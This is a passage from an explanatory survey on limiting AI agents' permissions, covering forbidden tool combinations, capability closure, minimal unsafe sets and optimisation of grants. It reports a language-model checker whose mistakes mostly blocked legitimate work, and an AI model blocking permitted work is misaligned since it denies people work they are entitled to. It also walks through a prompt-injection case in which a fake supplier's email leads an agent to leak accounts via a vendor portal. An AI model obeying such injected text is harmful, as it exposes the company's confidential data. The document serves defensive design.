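The authors tested 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. The main version decided all 20 correctly, as did an ordinary hand-written program and a language model with full instructions. Weakening the program and the language model showed that accurate labels are not enough without rules for combining them. Without source-to-sink reasoning, the program still judged all 12 single calls correctly but only four of the eight longer workflows, and each of its four mistakes let a forbidden workflow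 through. The language model, given all the facts about the tools but not the explicit rules or the table of risky combinations, got 15 of the 20 right, and four of its five mistakes blocked legitimate work.

Ravindran and Deochake report that the solver added almost no overhead. The effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules, defining exceptions for legitimate work and checking the decisions. Because they developed the scenarios alongside the rules, they treat the perfect scores only as evidence that the programs follow the rules, not that the rules would cover a real company's work. Even the longer scenarios combined only a few actions.

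### Removing a forbidden combination from a grant

When a screen finds a forbidden combination, somebody has to decide which permission to remove. Noyan proposes to automate this decision in three stages. The first limits which permissions an agent in a given department may hold. In the second, a program called a classifier reads the agent's task and predicts which of those permissions the task needs. The third removes forbidden combinations from the result. In Noyan's invented company, an agent that can read the database may not also email outsiders or make web requests. If the first two stages produce such a combination, the third removes the permission to send those emails or make web requests and keeps the database access.

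A fixed choice like this is predictable but can be wasteful. If LEDGER counts as database access, the filter would respond to a request for all seven purchasing permissions by granting everything except SEND. This is the 18-hour grant that passes the lethal trifecta but still contains {MAIL, PAY} and {VENDOR, PAY}. The filter would also remove SEND from the safe 17-hour grant, which has no access to the mailbox, and the company would lose five hours a week with no gain in safety. Noyan recognises that bans can be too broad. Companies often combine database access with web requests to their own internal systems, so the rule has to distinguish internal addresses from public ones.

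The second stage could also leave out CHECK when an employee writes "pay this invoice", and the filter would not detect the omission because it only removes permissions. A further step would have to compare the final grant with the list of requirements and either add CHECK or remove PAY.

Noyan has not yet trained the classifier or tested the three stages together. The published work is a set of 600 office tasks for the invented company. A language model wrote the tasks and then, in a separate step, labelled them with the permissions they needed. In the first version, 46 labels exceeded a department's ceiling. Most of the tasks with these labels were plausible, so Noyan raised some ceilings and clarified the policy on other tasks. In the next version, only three labels exceeded the ceiling.

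Invented tasks can expose gaps in a company's permission policy before employees run into them. The fall from 46 to three doesn't measure protection against attacks, and part of it comes from allowing more. For example, three departments gained the right to read email, which exposes their agents to text from outsiders and gives the combination filter more to screen. Only one reviewer, Noyan, checked 60 of the 600 tasks and settled the disagreements with the model. A researcher would have to run agents under the filter, with real tasks and real attempts at prompt injection, to learn whether it prevents leaks and how much legitimate work it blocks.

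## Mapping dependencies and computing which combinations are unsafe

Screening for dangerous patterns depends on every permission being labelled correctly, but some abilities appear only when an agent holds several permissions together. To find these abilities, a company can write rules stating what each permission or group of permissions makes possible, then have a program apply the rules until nothing new appears. The program can then check any proposed grant, including one that matches no known pattern.

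### Why arrows between pairs are not enough

In an ordinary dependency graph, each point is an ability, and an arrow from one ability to another means that an agent with the first can get the second without anything else. This works for MAIL, because an agent that reads the supplier mailbox can receive an outsider's instructions whatever other permissions it has.

The graph doesn't work for {VENDOR, PAY}. An arrow from either permission to "the company pays money it does not owe" would mean that an agent with that permission alone can cause the loss, which is false. Without either arrow, the graph wrongly shows the pair as safe.

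Spera proves that no other arrangement of arrows can help. Suppose a graph correctly showed that VENDOR and PAY can cause the loss together but not alone. It would need a route of arrows to the loss from at least one of them, but that route would wrongly show that the permission it starts from can cause the loss alone. You could add an artificial point called "VENDOR and PAY", but a reader would have to know that this point needs both its incoming arrows, while every other point needs only one.

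A directed hypergraph can represent this "and" directly. It consists of a set of abilities and a set of rules, each with one or more inputs and one or more outputs. When the agent has all of a rule's inputs, it gains all of that rule's outputs. An ordinary arrow is a rule with one input and one output. If there are two ways to gain the same ability, the hypergraph has two rules with the same output.

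The purchasing agent's dependency map includes five abilities besides its seven permissions. The agent is *steered* if an outsider can give it instructions, *informed* if it can see confidential figures, and has an *outlet* if it can get data to an outsider. The other two abilities are the forbidden outcomes, a *leak* of the accounts and a *loss* of money that the company did not owe. Six enabling rules connect the permissions and abilities.

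| Rule | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAIL | steered |
| 2 | LEDGER | informed |
| 3 | SEND | outlet |
| 4 | steered, informed, outlet | leak (forbidden) |
| 5 | steered, PAY | loss (forbidden) |
| 6 | VENDOR, PAY | loss (forbidden) |

DRAFT and CHECK appear in none of the rules, because neither gives the agent a further ability that matters here.

### Computing the closure

The closure of a grant is the smallest set that contains the granted permissions and the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all in the set. A program could find it by going through the rules again and again until a whole pass adds nothing. Spera gives a faster method, which keeps a counter for each rule:

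1. Set each rule's counter to its number of inputs, and note for each ability which rules use it.
2. Mark the granted permissions as reached and put them on a waiting list.
3. Take one ability off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that uses it.
4. If a counter falls to zero, the rule fires. Mark any of its outputs that are new as reached and add them to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

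The grant is unsafe if the program has reached a forbidden outcome.

The next table applies this to the 12-hour grant of MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR, DRAFT and CHECK, which the administrator arrived at by considering the mailbox first.

| Taken off the list | Counters that change | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL | Rule 1: from 1 to 0 | steered |
| LEDGER | Rule 2: from 1 to 0 | informed |
| VENDOR | Rule 6: from 2 to 1 | – |
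| DRAFT | – | – |
| CHECK | – | – |
| steered | Rule 4: from 3 to 2; rule 5: from 2 to 1 | – |
| informed | Rule 4: from 2 to 1 | – |

The list is now empty. The closure contains the five permissions, *steered* and *informed*, so the grant is safe under these six rules.

Each ability joins the list at most once, and each rule's counter falls at most once per input. With n abilities and m rules of at most k inputs each, the work is therefore at most proportional to n + mk, so it grows linearly with the size of the hypergraph. In this example, that is at most 12 removals from the list and 10 subtractions. Scanning all the rules repeatedly instead could take time proportional to n × m × k. Judging a proposed set takes only one closure, even for an assistant with 40 tools.

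The method, which logicians call forward chaining, is much older than AI agents. Spera traces the theory behind it to a 1976 paper by Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski.

The counters are useful even when the grant is safe. At the end of the run, the counters for rules 4, 5 and 6 are all at one, so each rule is one input away from a forbidden outcome. Spera uses rules like these to find useful abilities that an agent is one step from gaining, and calls the missing inputs the "near-miss frontier". An administrator can use the missing inputs as a list of facts to recheck. Here they are PAY, which the company knows it has refused, and *outlet*, which the agent lacks only if nobody has overlooked a way to send data out.

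### A late discovery about vendor records

Suppose the company has overlooked a rule. Its inventory lists VENDOR as sending data to nobody, but an employee who deals with suppliers mentions that notes on vendor records appear on a portal where suppliers log in to see their own details. The agent can write such notes when it creates a record, so the inventory is wrong. The company adds a seventh rule, under which VENDOR gives *outlet*.

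The program can continue from where it stopped. VENDOR is already in the closure, so the new rule fires and adds *outlet* to the list. When the program takes *outlet* off the list, rule 4's counter falls from one to zero and the agent reaches *leak*, so the 12-hour grant is unsafe. Someone posing as a supplier could email an instruction to copy figures from the accounts into the notes on a new vendor record. They could then log in to the portal and read the figures without the agent ever sending an email.

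{MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR} is now a fourth minimal unsafe set. The portal rule makes only four more of the 128 possible sets unsafe: these three permissions, with or without DRAFT and with or without CHECK. Every other set that contains the three also contains SEND or PAY, and was already unsafe. The administrator had approved one of the four newly unsafe sets. Without VENDOR, that grant would be safe again and save 10 hours a week. The 17-hour grant includes neither MAIL nor VENDOR, so the portal rule doesn't affect it.

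Labeling VENDOR "can send outside" would have been enough to catch this leak, because a screen for the lethal trifecta would find that label. But if the portal showed notes only on approved records, and the agent could request an eighth permission to approve them, neither VENDOR nor the new permission could send data outside on its own, so the label would be wrong for both. A rule that takes both permissions as inputs can state exactly that the two together can send data outside.

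Deleting a rule takes more care than adding one. If the company stopped showing notes on the portal, the program could not just remove *outlet*, because an agent with SEND would still have an outlet. *Capability Safety as Datalog* recommends a standard database method called delete and re-derive. The program removes everything that depended on the deleted rule, then restores whatever still follows from the remaining rules. In a family of examples constructed for the paper, this saves more work as the system grows, but for a system with 12 abilities it is simpler to start again.

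### Why a list of forbidden pairs fails

A company might prefer something simpler, such as a list of pairs of permissions that no agent may hold together. This is enough for {MAIL, PAY} and {VENDOR, PAY}, but it cannot express {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}, which has three permissions.

The list rejects a set only if the set contains a forbidden pair. {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR} contains three pairs, so the list must forbid at least one of them, and all three are safe:

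- Forbidding MAIL with LEDGER rules out the safe 10-hour grant of MAIL, LEDGER, DRAFT and CHECK.
- Forbidding LEDGER with VENDOR rules out the 13-hour grant of every permission except MAIL and PAY.
- Forbidding MAIL with VENDOR rules out an agent that reads supplier emails, replies to them and creates vendor records, which saves 11 hours.

Forbidding MAIL and LEDGER together would do the least harm here, since it also rules out {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and leaves the 17-hour grant available. But the company could no longer have one agent compare a supplier's email with the accounts, even if that agent couldn't send data out.

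### Safe sets with an unsafe union

The central theorem of Spera's March 2026 paper is that two safe sets of abilities can be unsafe together. The proof needs only three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

An agent with only u₁ can't fire the rule, so its closure is {u₁} and it is safe. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. If the two agents pool their abilities, the rule fires and the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which contains the forbidden ability f. VENDOR, PAY and *loss* are an example of u₁, u₂ and f.

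This is the smallest possible example, because a forbidden outcome that two safe sets reach only together needs at least two inputs and must differ from both. The example also needs the rule with two inputs. If every rule had a single input, two agents could reach nothing together that one of them couldn't reach alone, so the union of two safe sets would always be safe.

The proof is correct and very simple. Spera calls it the first formal proof of the result for systems that combine capabilities, though the effect had long been known.

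The same three abilities disprove another theorem in the paper. Spera defines the gain from an addition as the number of abilities it adds to the closure, and claims that this gain is submodular, which means that an addition never gains more when the agent already has more. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone gains one ability, but adding both gains three. Adding u₂ therefore gains two abilities once the agent has u₁, which contradicts the theorem. The proof relies on the claim, which Spera attributes to a textbook by Satoru Fujishige, that closures always have diminishing returns. The example disproves this claim too. A rule that needs several inputs produces increasing returns when the last input is added, and the paper is about such rules.

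The error matters because Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy method works well. A greedy method repeatedly adds the ability with the largest immediate gain. If gains are submodular, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Without submodularity, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an agent may receive two more permissions out of four. A and B together unlock 100 further abilities but none separately, while C and D unlock one each. The greedy method picks C and D, because each adds two abilities (itself and the one it unlocks), while A or B alone adds only one. The agent gains four abilities, although A and B would have given it 102. Spera's guarantee for a greedy defence against attackers also relies on submodularity, so it needs a new proof too.

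### Finding the minimal unsafe sets

A company that knows its minimal unsafe sets can compare each grant with the list and explain every refusal. A program can find these sets by recording, for each ability, the smallest sets of permissions that produce it. *Steered* comes from {MAIL} and *informed* from {LEDGER}, while *outlet* comes from either {SEND} or {VENDOR}. Rule 4 needs all three abilities, so the program merges one set for each, which gives {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}. Rules 5 and 6 give {MAIL, PAY} and {VENDOR, PAY} in the same way. The program would then discard any set that contains another, but none of these four does.

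*Capability Safety as Datalog* equates this record with what database researchers call why-provenance, a list of the stored facts that are enough to produce an answer. Datalog is a database language of if-then rules, and the paper proves that capability hypergraphs correspond exactly to its simplest form, in which the rules contain no variables. Rule 6 becomes "if the agent has VENDOR and the agent has PAY, then there is a loss". The two kinds of rules were already known to be similar, but an exact match lets a company use existing Datalog software to compute closures, update them and show the chain of rules behind each result. Some systems also use Datalog to decide whether to allow an agent's live actions.

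Checking whether a given set is minimal takes very little work. For {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR}, one closure shows that the set reaches *leak*. Three more closures show that removing any member makes it safe:

- Without MAIL, nobody can steer the agent.
- Without LEDGER, it has no confidential figures.
- Without VENDOR, it has no outlet.

In general, a program needs one closure for the whole set and one for each member.

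Spera nevertheless claims that this problem is coNP-complete. Computer scientists know of no fast method for any coNP-complete problem, and most think that none exists. If the claim were true, the short procedure above would be such a method and would prove that P equals NP. Spera's mistake is to derive the claim from the supposed difficulty of recognising a minimal transversal. A transversal of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family. Spera cites a 1995 paper by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob for the claim that recognising a minimal transversal is coNP-complete, but recognising one is easy too. You check that it shares an element with every set, then check that it no longer does when you remove any one element. The second version of Spera's paper still makes both the coNP-completeness claim and the one about submodularity, and *Capability Safety as Datalog*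 repeats the first.

The correction helps a reviewer, because a program can quickly reduce any unsafe grant to a minimal unsafe set. The program tries removing each permission in turn and restores it only if the remaining permissions are safe. Starting with all seven permissions, it can remove MAIL, LEDGER and SEND, because the remaining permissions still include the unsafe pair {VENDOR, PAY}. Removing VENDOR would make the rest safe, so the program restores it. It then removes DRAFT and CHECK but keeps PAY. After computing seven closures, it gives the reviewer {VENDOR, PAY} as a reason for refusing the grant. Trying the permissions in a different order could produce one of the other three minimal unsafe sets.

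Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be very hard because there may be too many. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs ten abilities, and either of two permissions provides each one. A minimal unsafe set takes one permission from each pair, so 20 permissions give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets. With 20 abilities and 40 permissions, there are more than a million.

Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard. If some permissions provide several of the necessary abilities, it requires finding the fewest permissions that together provide all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a company usually needs neither the full list nor the smallest set, since computing one closure is enough to decide whether a particular grant is safe.

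### Getting the rules right

The program can give a wrong answer if its rules are wrong or incomplete. In the portal example, a missing rule can make an unsafe grant look safe. A published example shows the opposite error, where a safe grant looks unsafe.

*From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the method to customer service at a telecoms company. The example has 12 abilities, six rules and three agents, which handle billing, service and payments. According to Spera, each agent is safe alone, but the billing and payment agents are unsafe together because they can then export account data in bulk.

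Under the published rules, each of the three agents is unsafe on its own. Each can classify what a customer wants and look up the customer's record. Under one rule, an agent that can classify requests gains access to billing histories. Under another, an agent that can both classify requests and look up records gains access to payment histories. A third rule combines billing and payment histories into the forbidden bulk export. Starting from just the two abilities that the agents share, the algorithm reaches 11 of the 12 abilities, including the export. However, Spera lists a closure of only six abilities for the billing agent.

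The slip doesn't affect the theorem, whose proof uses a different example. But *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the error by describing the billing and payment agents as individually safe. The telecoms paper has a similar problem with its first proposition, about useful abilities that emerge when agents cooperate. The printed proof shows that the proposition's own pair of agents does not work, then tries two more pairs before finding one that does. A company should let a program compute the closures, even for only a dozen abilities.

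The telecoms rules may also confuse two meanings of "enables". An agent has to know what a customer wants before it looks up the right bill, but knowing this doesn't give it access to the billing system. The first rule would then be a requirement (something an agent needs) rather than an enabling rule (something that gives an agent a new ability). In the purchasing example, if somebody made the same mistake and entered the requirements as "LEDGER gives DRAFT" and "DRAFT and CHECK give PAY", the program would treat any agent with LEDGER and CHECK as able to release payments. It would then reject the safe 10-hour grant, because that grant also includes MAIL. Before adding an enabling rule, the company should check whether an agent with the inputs could obtain the output without anybody's further permission.

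Writing rules with several inputs is worth the trouble only if such dependencies are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs overall. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where models call a large collection of online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which tests the automation of multi-step tasks. An automatic rule identified the dependencies. Annotators agreed well on a sample of a tenth of the recordings, scoring 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Spera acknowledges that the rule could still count too many or too few dependencies, and that one team processed both benchmarks in the same way. Tests on two more benchmarks, AgentBench and Gorilla, were still pending.

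These figures suggest that graphs with only pairwise arrows would misrepresent a large share of agents' work. Spera says they are not evidence of any safety incident in a working system, and they do not measure how often grants are dangerous. To measure that, a researcher would need real grants and each company's list of forbidden outcomes, and would then count the grants whose closures contain a forbidden outcome.

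The same study also found that a planner using a fixed sequence of steps made mistakes in 38.2% of the runs with joint dependencies when the steps finished at different times. The planner scheduled a step before all its inputs were ready, which is a planning error whether or not the step is dangerous. *Capability Safety as Datalog* incorrectly describes each of these errors as two safe sets that together reach a forbidden ability, and wrongly attributes the runs to the telecoms system instead of the public benchmarks.

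Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, projects that it would be worth $20.7 million a year to a telecoms company, but offers no measurements from a working system. Anyone can check the three-element proof and run the closure algorithm, which are the parts of the method that matter most here.

### When removing a permission makes a grant unsafe

Removing a permission never adds anything to the closure, so the algorithm cannot detect a missing safeguard. For example, the set {LEDGER, DRAFT, CHECK, PAY} is safe, but removing CHECK makes it unsafe. The algorithm misses this because CHECK appears in none of the seven rules and the closure of the smaller set contains no forbidden outcome.

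Adding more rules of the same kind can't remove this limit of the model. *Capability Safety as Datalog* proves that such rules can never express a condition that new facts make false. Its example is whether an agent has an even number of permissions, which changes each time the agent gains one. Another is "the agent has PAY but not CHECK", which stops being true when the agent receives CHECK. The paper therefore limits its results to systems whose rules have only positive inputs.

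The simplest remedy is to list the requirements separately and check them before computing the closure. A grant with PAY but without CHECK fails at that stage. Alternatively, the company can treat the absence of a safeguard as an ability. Whenever a grant lacks CHECK, the program adds the item *unchecked* to the starting list, and an eighth rule derives *loss* from PAY and *unchecked*. Removing CHECK now adds an item, so the closure algorithm gives the right answer and still takes little computation. Languages such as Answer Set Programming, which ToolGuardian uses, let a programmer write "not CHECK" directly.

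Either way, the administrator has to run the check again after withdrawing a permission as well as after granting one. A list of minimal unsafe sets of permissions is no longer enough by itself, because adding the missing safeguard to an unsafe set such as {LEDGER, DRAFT, PAY} makes it safe.

The model also does not represent time. Once an agent has reached an ability, that ability stays in the closure. Spera contrasts this with Petri nets, an older kind of model in which a step can use up its inputs. If the purchasing agent finished with the accounts, lost LEDGER and everything it had read there, and only then opened the mailbox, it could not send the figures to an attacker. The closure would still contain both *steered* and *informed*, which would count as a leak if the agent had an outlet. Such a false alarm is safe but can keep the company from getting useful work done.

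### Permissions that create permissions

The closure algorithm always finishes because the list of abilities is fixed and each can join the closure only once. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* that if the list can keep growing because the system can create new users and objects, no algorithm can decide in every case whether someone could gain a permission they shouldn't have.

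Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A command checks certain cells for certain rights. If it finds them, it may add or delete rights, or create or remove rows and columns. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't already have it, and proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system of this kind.

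The proof uses the table as a computer's memory, which can grow as large as any program needs because commands can create rows and columns. The commands simulate an arbitrary program step by step, and the right appears in a new cell exactly if the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so no algorithm can always decide whether the right will spread. If commands can't create rows or columns, an algorithm exists, but it may take too long to be useful on a large system.

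This difficulty doesn't arise with the purchasing agent, because the vendor records it can create with VENDOR hold no permissions. A permission to start new agents, install tools or issue access tokens would be different, because each new agent or token might carry permissions, including the permission to create more.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all such systems, but a particular system may still be easy to analyse. A company can also avoid the problem by adding a rule that treats any agent able to create accounts as having every permission that any account could hold. The list of abilities is then fixed again and the closure takes one short computation, but the company will refuse some grants that would have been safe.

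## Choosing the most useful set that breaks no rule

Computing the closure of a grant shows whether it is safe, but not whether another safe grant would be more useful. The purchasing agent's administrator granted permissions that saved between 11 and 17 hours a week, depending on the order of the requests. The administrator could not tell whether another set would save more without comparing whole sets.

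### Writing the rules as inequalities

Give each permission a variable that equals 1 if the company grants it and 0 if it doesn't. The comparison then becomes what mathematicians call a 0/1 programme, or integer programme, where "programme" means a plan and not a piece of software. It consists of a total to maximise and a list of inequalities that any acceptable answer must satisfy. The total here is the number of hours saved:

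4x_MAIL + 3x_LEDGER + 5x_SEND + 2x_VENDOR + 3x_DRAFT + 0x_CHECK + 6x_PAY

The company's three requirements and four minimal unsafe sets, including the one it discovered through the supplier portal, give seven inequalities.

| Rule | Inequality |
|---|---|
| DRAFT requires LEDGER | x_DRAFT ≤ x_LEDGER |
| PAY requires DRAFT | x_PAY ≤ x_DRAFT |
| PAY requires CHECK | x_PAY ≤ x_CHECK |
| {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} is unsafe | x_MAIL + x_LEDGER + x_SEND ≤ 2 |
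| {MAIL, LEDGER, VENDOR} is unsafe | x_MAIL + x_LEDGER + x_VENDOR ≤ 2 |
| {MAIL, PAY} is unsafe | x_MAIL + x_PAY ≤ 1 |
| {VENDOR, PAY} is unsafe | x_VENDOR + x_PAY ≤ 1 |

If x_PAY is 1, the third inequality requires x_CHECK to be 1 as well, so the agent can't get the payment permission without its safeguard. For each unsafe set of k permissions, a rule lets the agent hold at most k − 1 of them.

When there are too many minimal unsafe sets to list, the company can enter its enabling rules as inequalities instead. Each ability gets its own variable, and the rule that *steered*, *informed* and *outlet* together give *leak* becomes y_leak ≥ y_steered + y_informed + y_outlet − 2. If all three inputs are 1, y_leak must also be 1. Setting y_leak to 0 therefore rules out every grant that could leak the accounts. In the earlier example of ten abilities that each come from either of two permissions,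 this takes 21 inequalities instead of 1,024.

CHECK saves no time, so adding it to a grant without PAY doesn't change the total, and a solver might include it or leave it out. Subtracting a tenth of an hour for each permission settles such ties in favour of the smaller grant. The subtraction is at most 0.7 hours, so it can't reverse the order of two grants whose totals differ by an hour or more.

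### The best grant for the purchasing agent

Of the 128 possible sets, 56 meet the three requirements. Of these, 42 contain none of the three original unsafe sets, and 38 remain after the company adds the portal rule. The best is {LEDGER, SEND, DRAFT, CHECK, PAY}, which saves 17 hours a week. The agent looks up what the company owes, pays invoices that employees have entered, and writes to suppliers, while employees keep reading the mailbox and creating vendor records.

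You can check by hand that no grant saves more than 17 hours. PAY conflicts with both MAIL and VENDOR. MAIL and VENDOR together save six hours, and PAY alone saves six, so these three permissions contribute at most six. LEDGER, SEND and DRAFT contribute at most 11, and CHECK contributes nothing. The 17-hour grant reaches both limits.

The next best grant, {LEDGER, SEND, VENDOR, DRAFT}, saves 13 hours. An administrator who knew about the portal but decided on requests as they arrived, with the mailbox first, would have to refuse SEND, VENDOR and PAY after granting MAIL and LEDGER. The agent would then save only 10 hours.

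Small mistakes in the values don't affect the choice. If only one value changes, another grant would overtake the 17-hour one only if PAY fell from six hours to below two, VENDOR rose from two to more than six, or MAIL rose from four to more than ten.

A mistake about the facts can matter much more. If suppliers typed the invoice descriptions in the accounts, {LEDGER, SEND} and {LEDGER, PAY} are unsafe, as the first section explained, and {LEDGER, VENDOR} is also unsafe because of the portal. Only 24 sets remain, and the best is {MAIL, SEND, VENDOR}, which saves 11 hours and shares only SEND with the earlier answer. The company could avoid most of this loss, recovering up to six hours a week, by hiding the descriptions from the agent so that LEDGER returns only amounts, dates and names of approved suppliers.

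The same calculation shows how much each safety rule reduces the hours saved. Without the rule against {VENDOR, PAY}, the best grant would contain everything except MAIL and save 19 hours. If having an employee approve each new vendor record made the pair safe, that check would therefore be worth up to two hours a week. A safeguard that made only {MAIL, PAY} safe would add nothing, because an agent with both would also need LEDGER, so it could have neither SEND nor VENDOR and would save only 16 hours.

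### When the choice is hard to compute

A program can try all 128 sets of seven permissions, but each additional permission doubles the number of sets. For agents with more permissions, how hard it is to find the best set depends on what kinds of rules the company has.

If the only rules are requirements and every permission is useful, the company should grant everything. The choice is harder when some permissions take more time than they save. Suppose an employee had to spend time maintaining CHECK. Because PAY saves six hours a week, granting both would be worthwhile if CHECK took two hours a week, but not if it took seven. In a larger system, one time-consuming safeguard may protect several useful permissions, which in turn need other safeguards, so the company can't judge each pair separately.

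Jean-Claude Picard showed in 1976 that a fast method still exists, because the problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut in a network. Imagine water flowing through pipes from a source to a drain. A pipe runs from the source to each useful permission, as wide as the permission is valuable, and another runs from each burdensome permission to the drain, as wide as its burden. A pipe of unlimited width runs from each permission to anything it requires. Closing a pipe at the source means giving up a permission, and closing one at the drain means accepting the burden of a safeguard. The minimum cut is the set of pipes with the smallest total width whose closure stops the water. It never includes an unlimited pipe, so it respects every requirement, and it gives the greatest total value after subtracting the burdens. Programs can find it quickly in very large networks.

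This shortcut fails when some pairs of permissions are forbidden. Suppose every permission saves one hour and the only rules forbid an agent from holding certain pairs together. The company then wants the largest set of permissions that contains no forbidden pair. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest unsafe set.

The company can also ask which permissions to remove. The removals have to include at least one member of every unsafe set, and finding the fewest is the hitting-set problem, one of 21 that Richard Karp proved to be NP-complete in 1972. For the purchasing agent, one removal can't be enough, because {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and {VENDOR, PAY} have no member in common. Three different pairs of removals would work:

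- Removing MAIL and VENDOR costs six hours.
- Removing MAIL and PAY costs ten.
- Removing LEDGER and PAY costs twelve, because DRAFT is useless without LEDGER.

A company that only counted removals would not distinguish between them. Noyan's filter, which always removes the same permission from a forbidden combination, does not account for the difference either.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a solver rarely has to examine every set. Like the short proof above, it calculates the most hours that any grant in a group could save, and discards the group if the best grant found so far saves more. An exact solver should therefore be practical for an agent with tens of permissions, or a few hundred if most rules involve only a few of them. If it runs out of time, it can still report the best grant found so far that obeys every rule, and an upper limit on the hours any other grant could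 save, so the company knows how many hours it might be missing.

### The smallest grant for one task

The company may want to give the agent only what it needs for the current task instead of one lasting grant. If each step needs one particular permission, there is exactly one smallest grant, which consists of those permissions and everything they require, directly or indirectly. For example, to pay an approved invoice, the agent needs PAY and therefore also DRAFT, CHECK and LEDGER. Computing a single closure is then enough to check whether the grant is safe.

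If a grant breaks a rule, adding permissions won't help, because the grant already includes every safeguard it requires. For example, an agent that answers suppliers' emails about unpaid bills needs MAIL, LEDGER and SEND, which together break a rule. The company has to change this task, for instance by having an employee send the replies.

When an agent can do a task in more than one way, there may be no single smallest set of permissions to grant. Suppose the agent has to tell a new supplier when the company will pay its first bill. It can look up the date, then either email it to the supplier or write it in the notes on the new vendor record, which the supplier can read on the portal. {LEDGER, SEND} and {LEDGER, VENDOR} are each enough, and neither contains the other.

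When a task has many steps, each with its own list of alternative permissions, the company has to grant at least one from each list. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem again. If some pairs of permissions are forbidden, even finding one safe grant that covers every step can be hard. A fast method exists if no step has more than two alternatives, but nobody knows a fast method that always works when steps can have three.

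*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to finish the same task by different plans, each needing different permissions. A plan can require every permission it includes even though another plan would do the job with less access. The paper therefore recommends comparing plans before trimming the permissions for any one of them.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an integer programme to find the smallest grant for a plan. It works with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing the password. The user approves one or more scopes, each of which authorises a list of operations. Scopes often overlap, so picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the smallest total. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations fall under scopes on more than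 one branch of the scope hierarchy.

The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to run. MiniScope gives each scope a 0/1 variable and a weight equal to the number of operations the scope authorises. The solver minimises the total weight of the chosen scopes, and each operation in the plan must be covered by at least one of them. Scopes that the user approved earlier stay fixed at 1, so the solver selects only the additional scopes with the lowest total weight, and the user decides whether to allow them.

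The researchers tested this on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with between 32 and 247 operations each. A language model wrote the user requests because no suitable records of real ones were available. For comparison, the researchers also asked language models to pick the scopes. They report that commercial models such as GPT-5 found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. Requests involving several applications were harder. For these, GPT-5's choices authorised on average 1.12 times as many operations as necessary, and those of the open model Qwen3-30B 2.19 times as many. Models have improved since, but the solver was also much faster. A request involving several applications took 4.91 seconds with no permission system, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

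The researchers also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector only let users read them.

MiniScope looks for a small grant but has no rules against dangerous combinations, and it solves each service separately. An agent that planned to read supplier emails, look up the accounts and write to an outsider would get the narrowest scope for each step, but together those scopes would still be {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND}. A company could add inequalities that exclude unsafe sets, but it would then have to solve all the services together.

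The weighting of permissions is also rough, since deleting a mailbox counts the same as listing its folders. Zhu and colleagues let developers choose a different weighting. Parkinson and colleagues propose weighting permissions in larger units, each covering one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a single repository.

### When several smallest grants exist

The answer can depend on the choice of measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined how often a task has several smallest grants, using Google's and Microsoft's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. Google's tables cover 517 programming interfaces with 23,852 operations, and 46% of the operations that need a scope accept more than one. Microsoft's tables cover 919 permissions for Graph, its interface to services such as Teams and Outlook.

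Xu calls a grant minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant authorises only part of what it authorises. Any two minimal grants therefore differ in what else they let the agent do. Among tasks built from the structure of the tables, 3.2% of Google's and 29.8–33.3% of Microsoft's, depending on the type of authorisation, had more than one minimal grant. These figures describe the tables, not agents' daily work, for which no public record exists.

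One example is reading information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are minimal for this task.

| Scope | Operations authorised | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The bigquery scope would be preferable by MiniScope's measure because it authorises fewer operations. A company that worried more about damage than disclosure would choose the other scope. Xu compared minimal grants on four measures: operations, changes, services and access to administrative functions. One grant was smaller on at least one measure but larger on another in 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7–23.4% of the pairs in the two main Microsoft modes.

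A vendor's risk ratings may not help in choosing between minimal grants. Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, but in its two main modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of minimal grants had equal ratings. For one task, the choice was between two permissions that Microsoft rates 4, one that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and one that reaches 11.

Xu also had six leading models choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which would be a nearly perfect score on a test of restraint. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option on the list was no larger on any of the four measures and smaller on at least one, so no sensible weighting of the measures would justify the model's pick.

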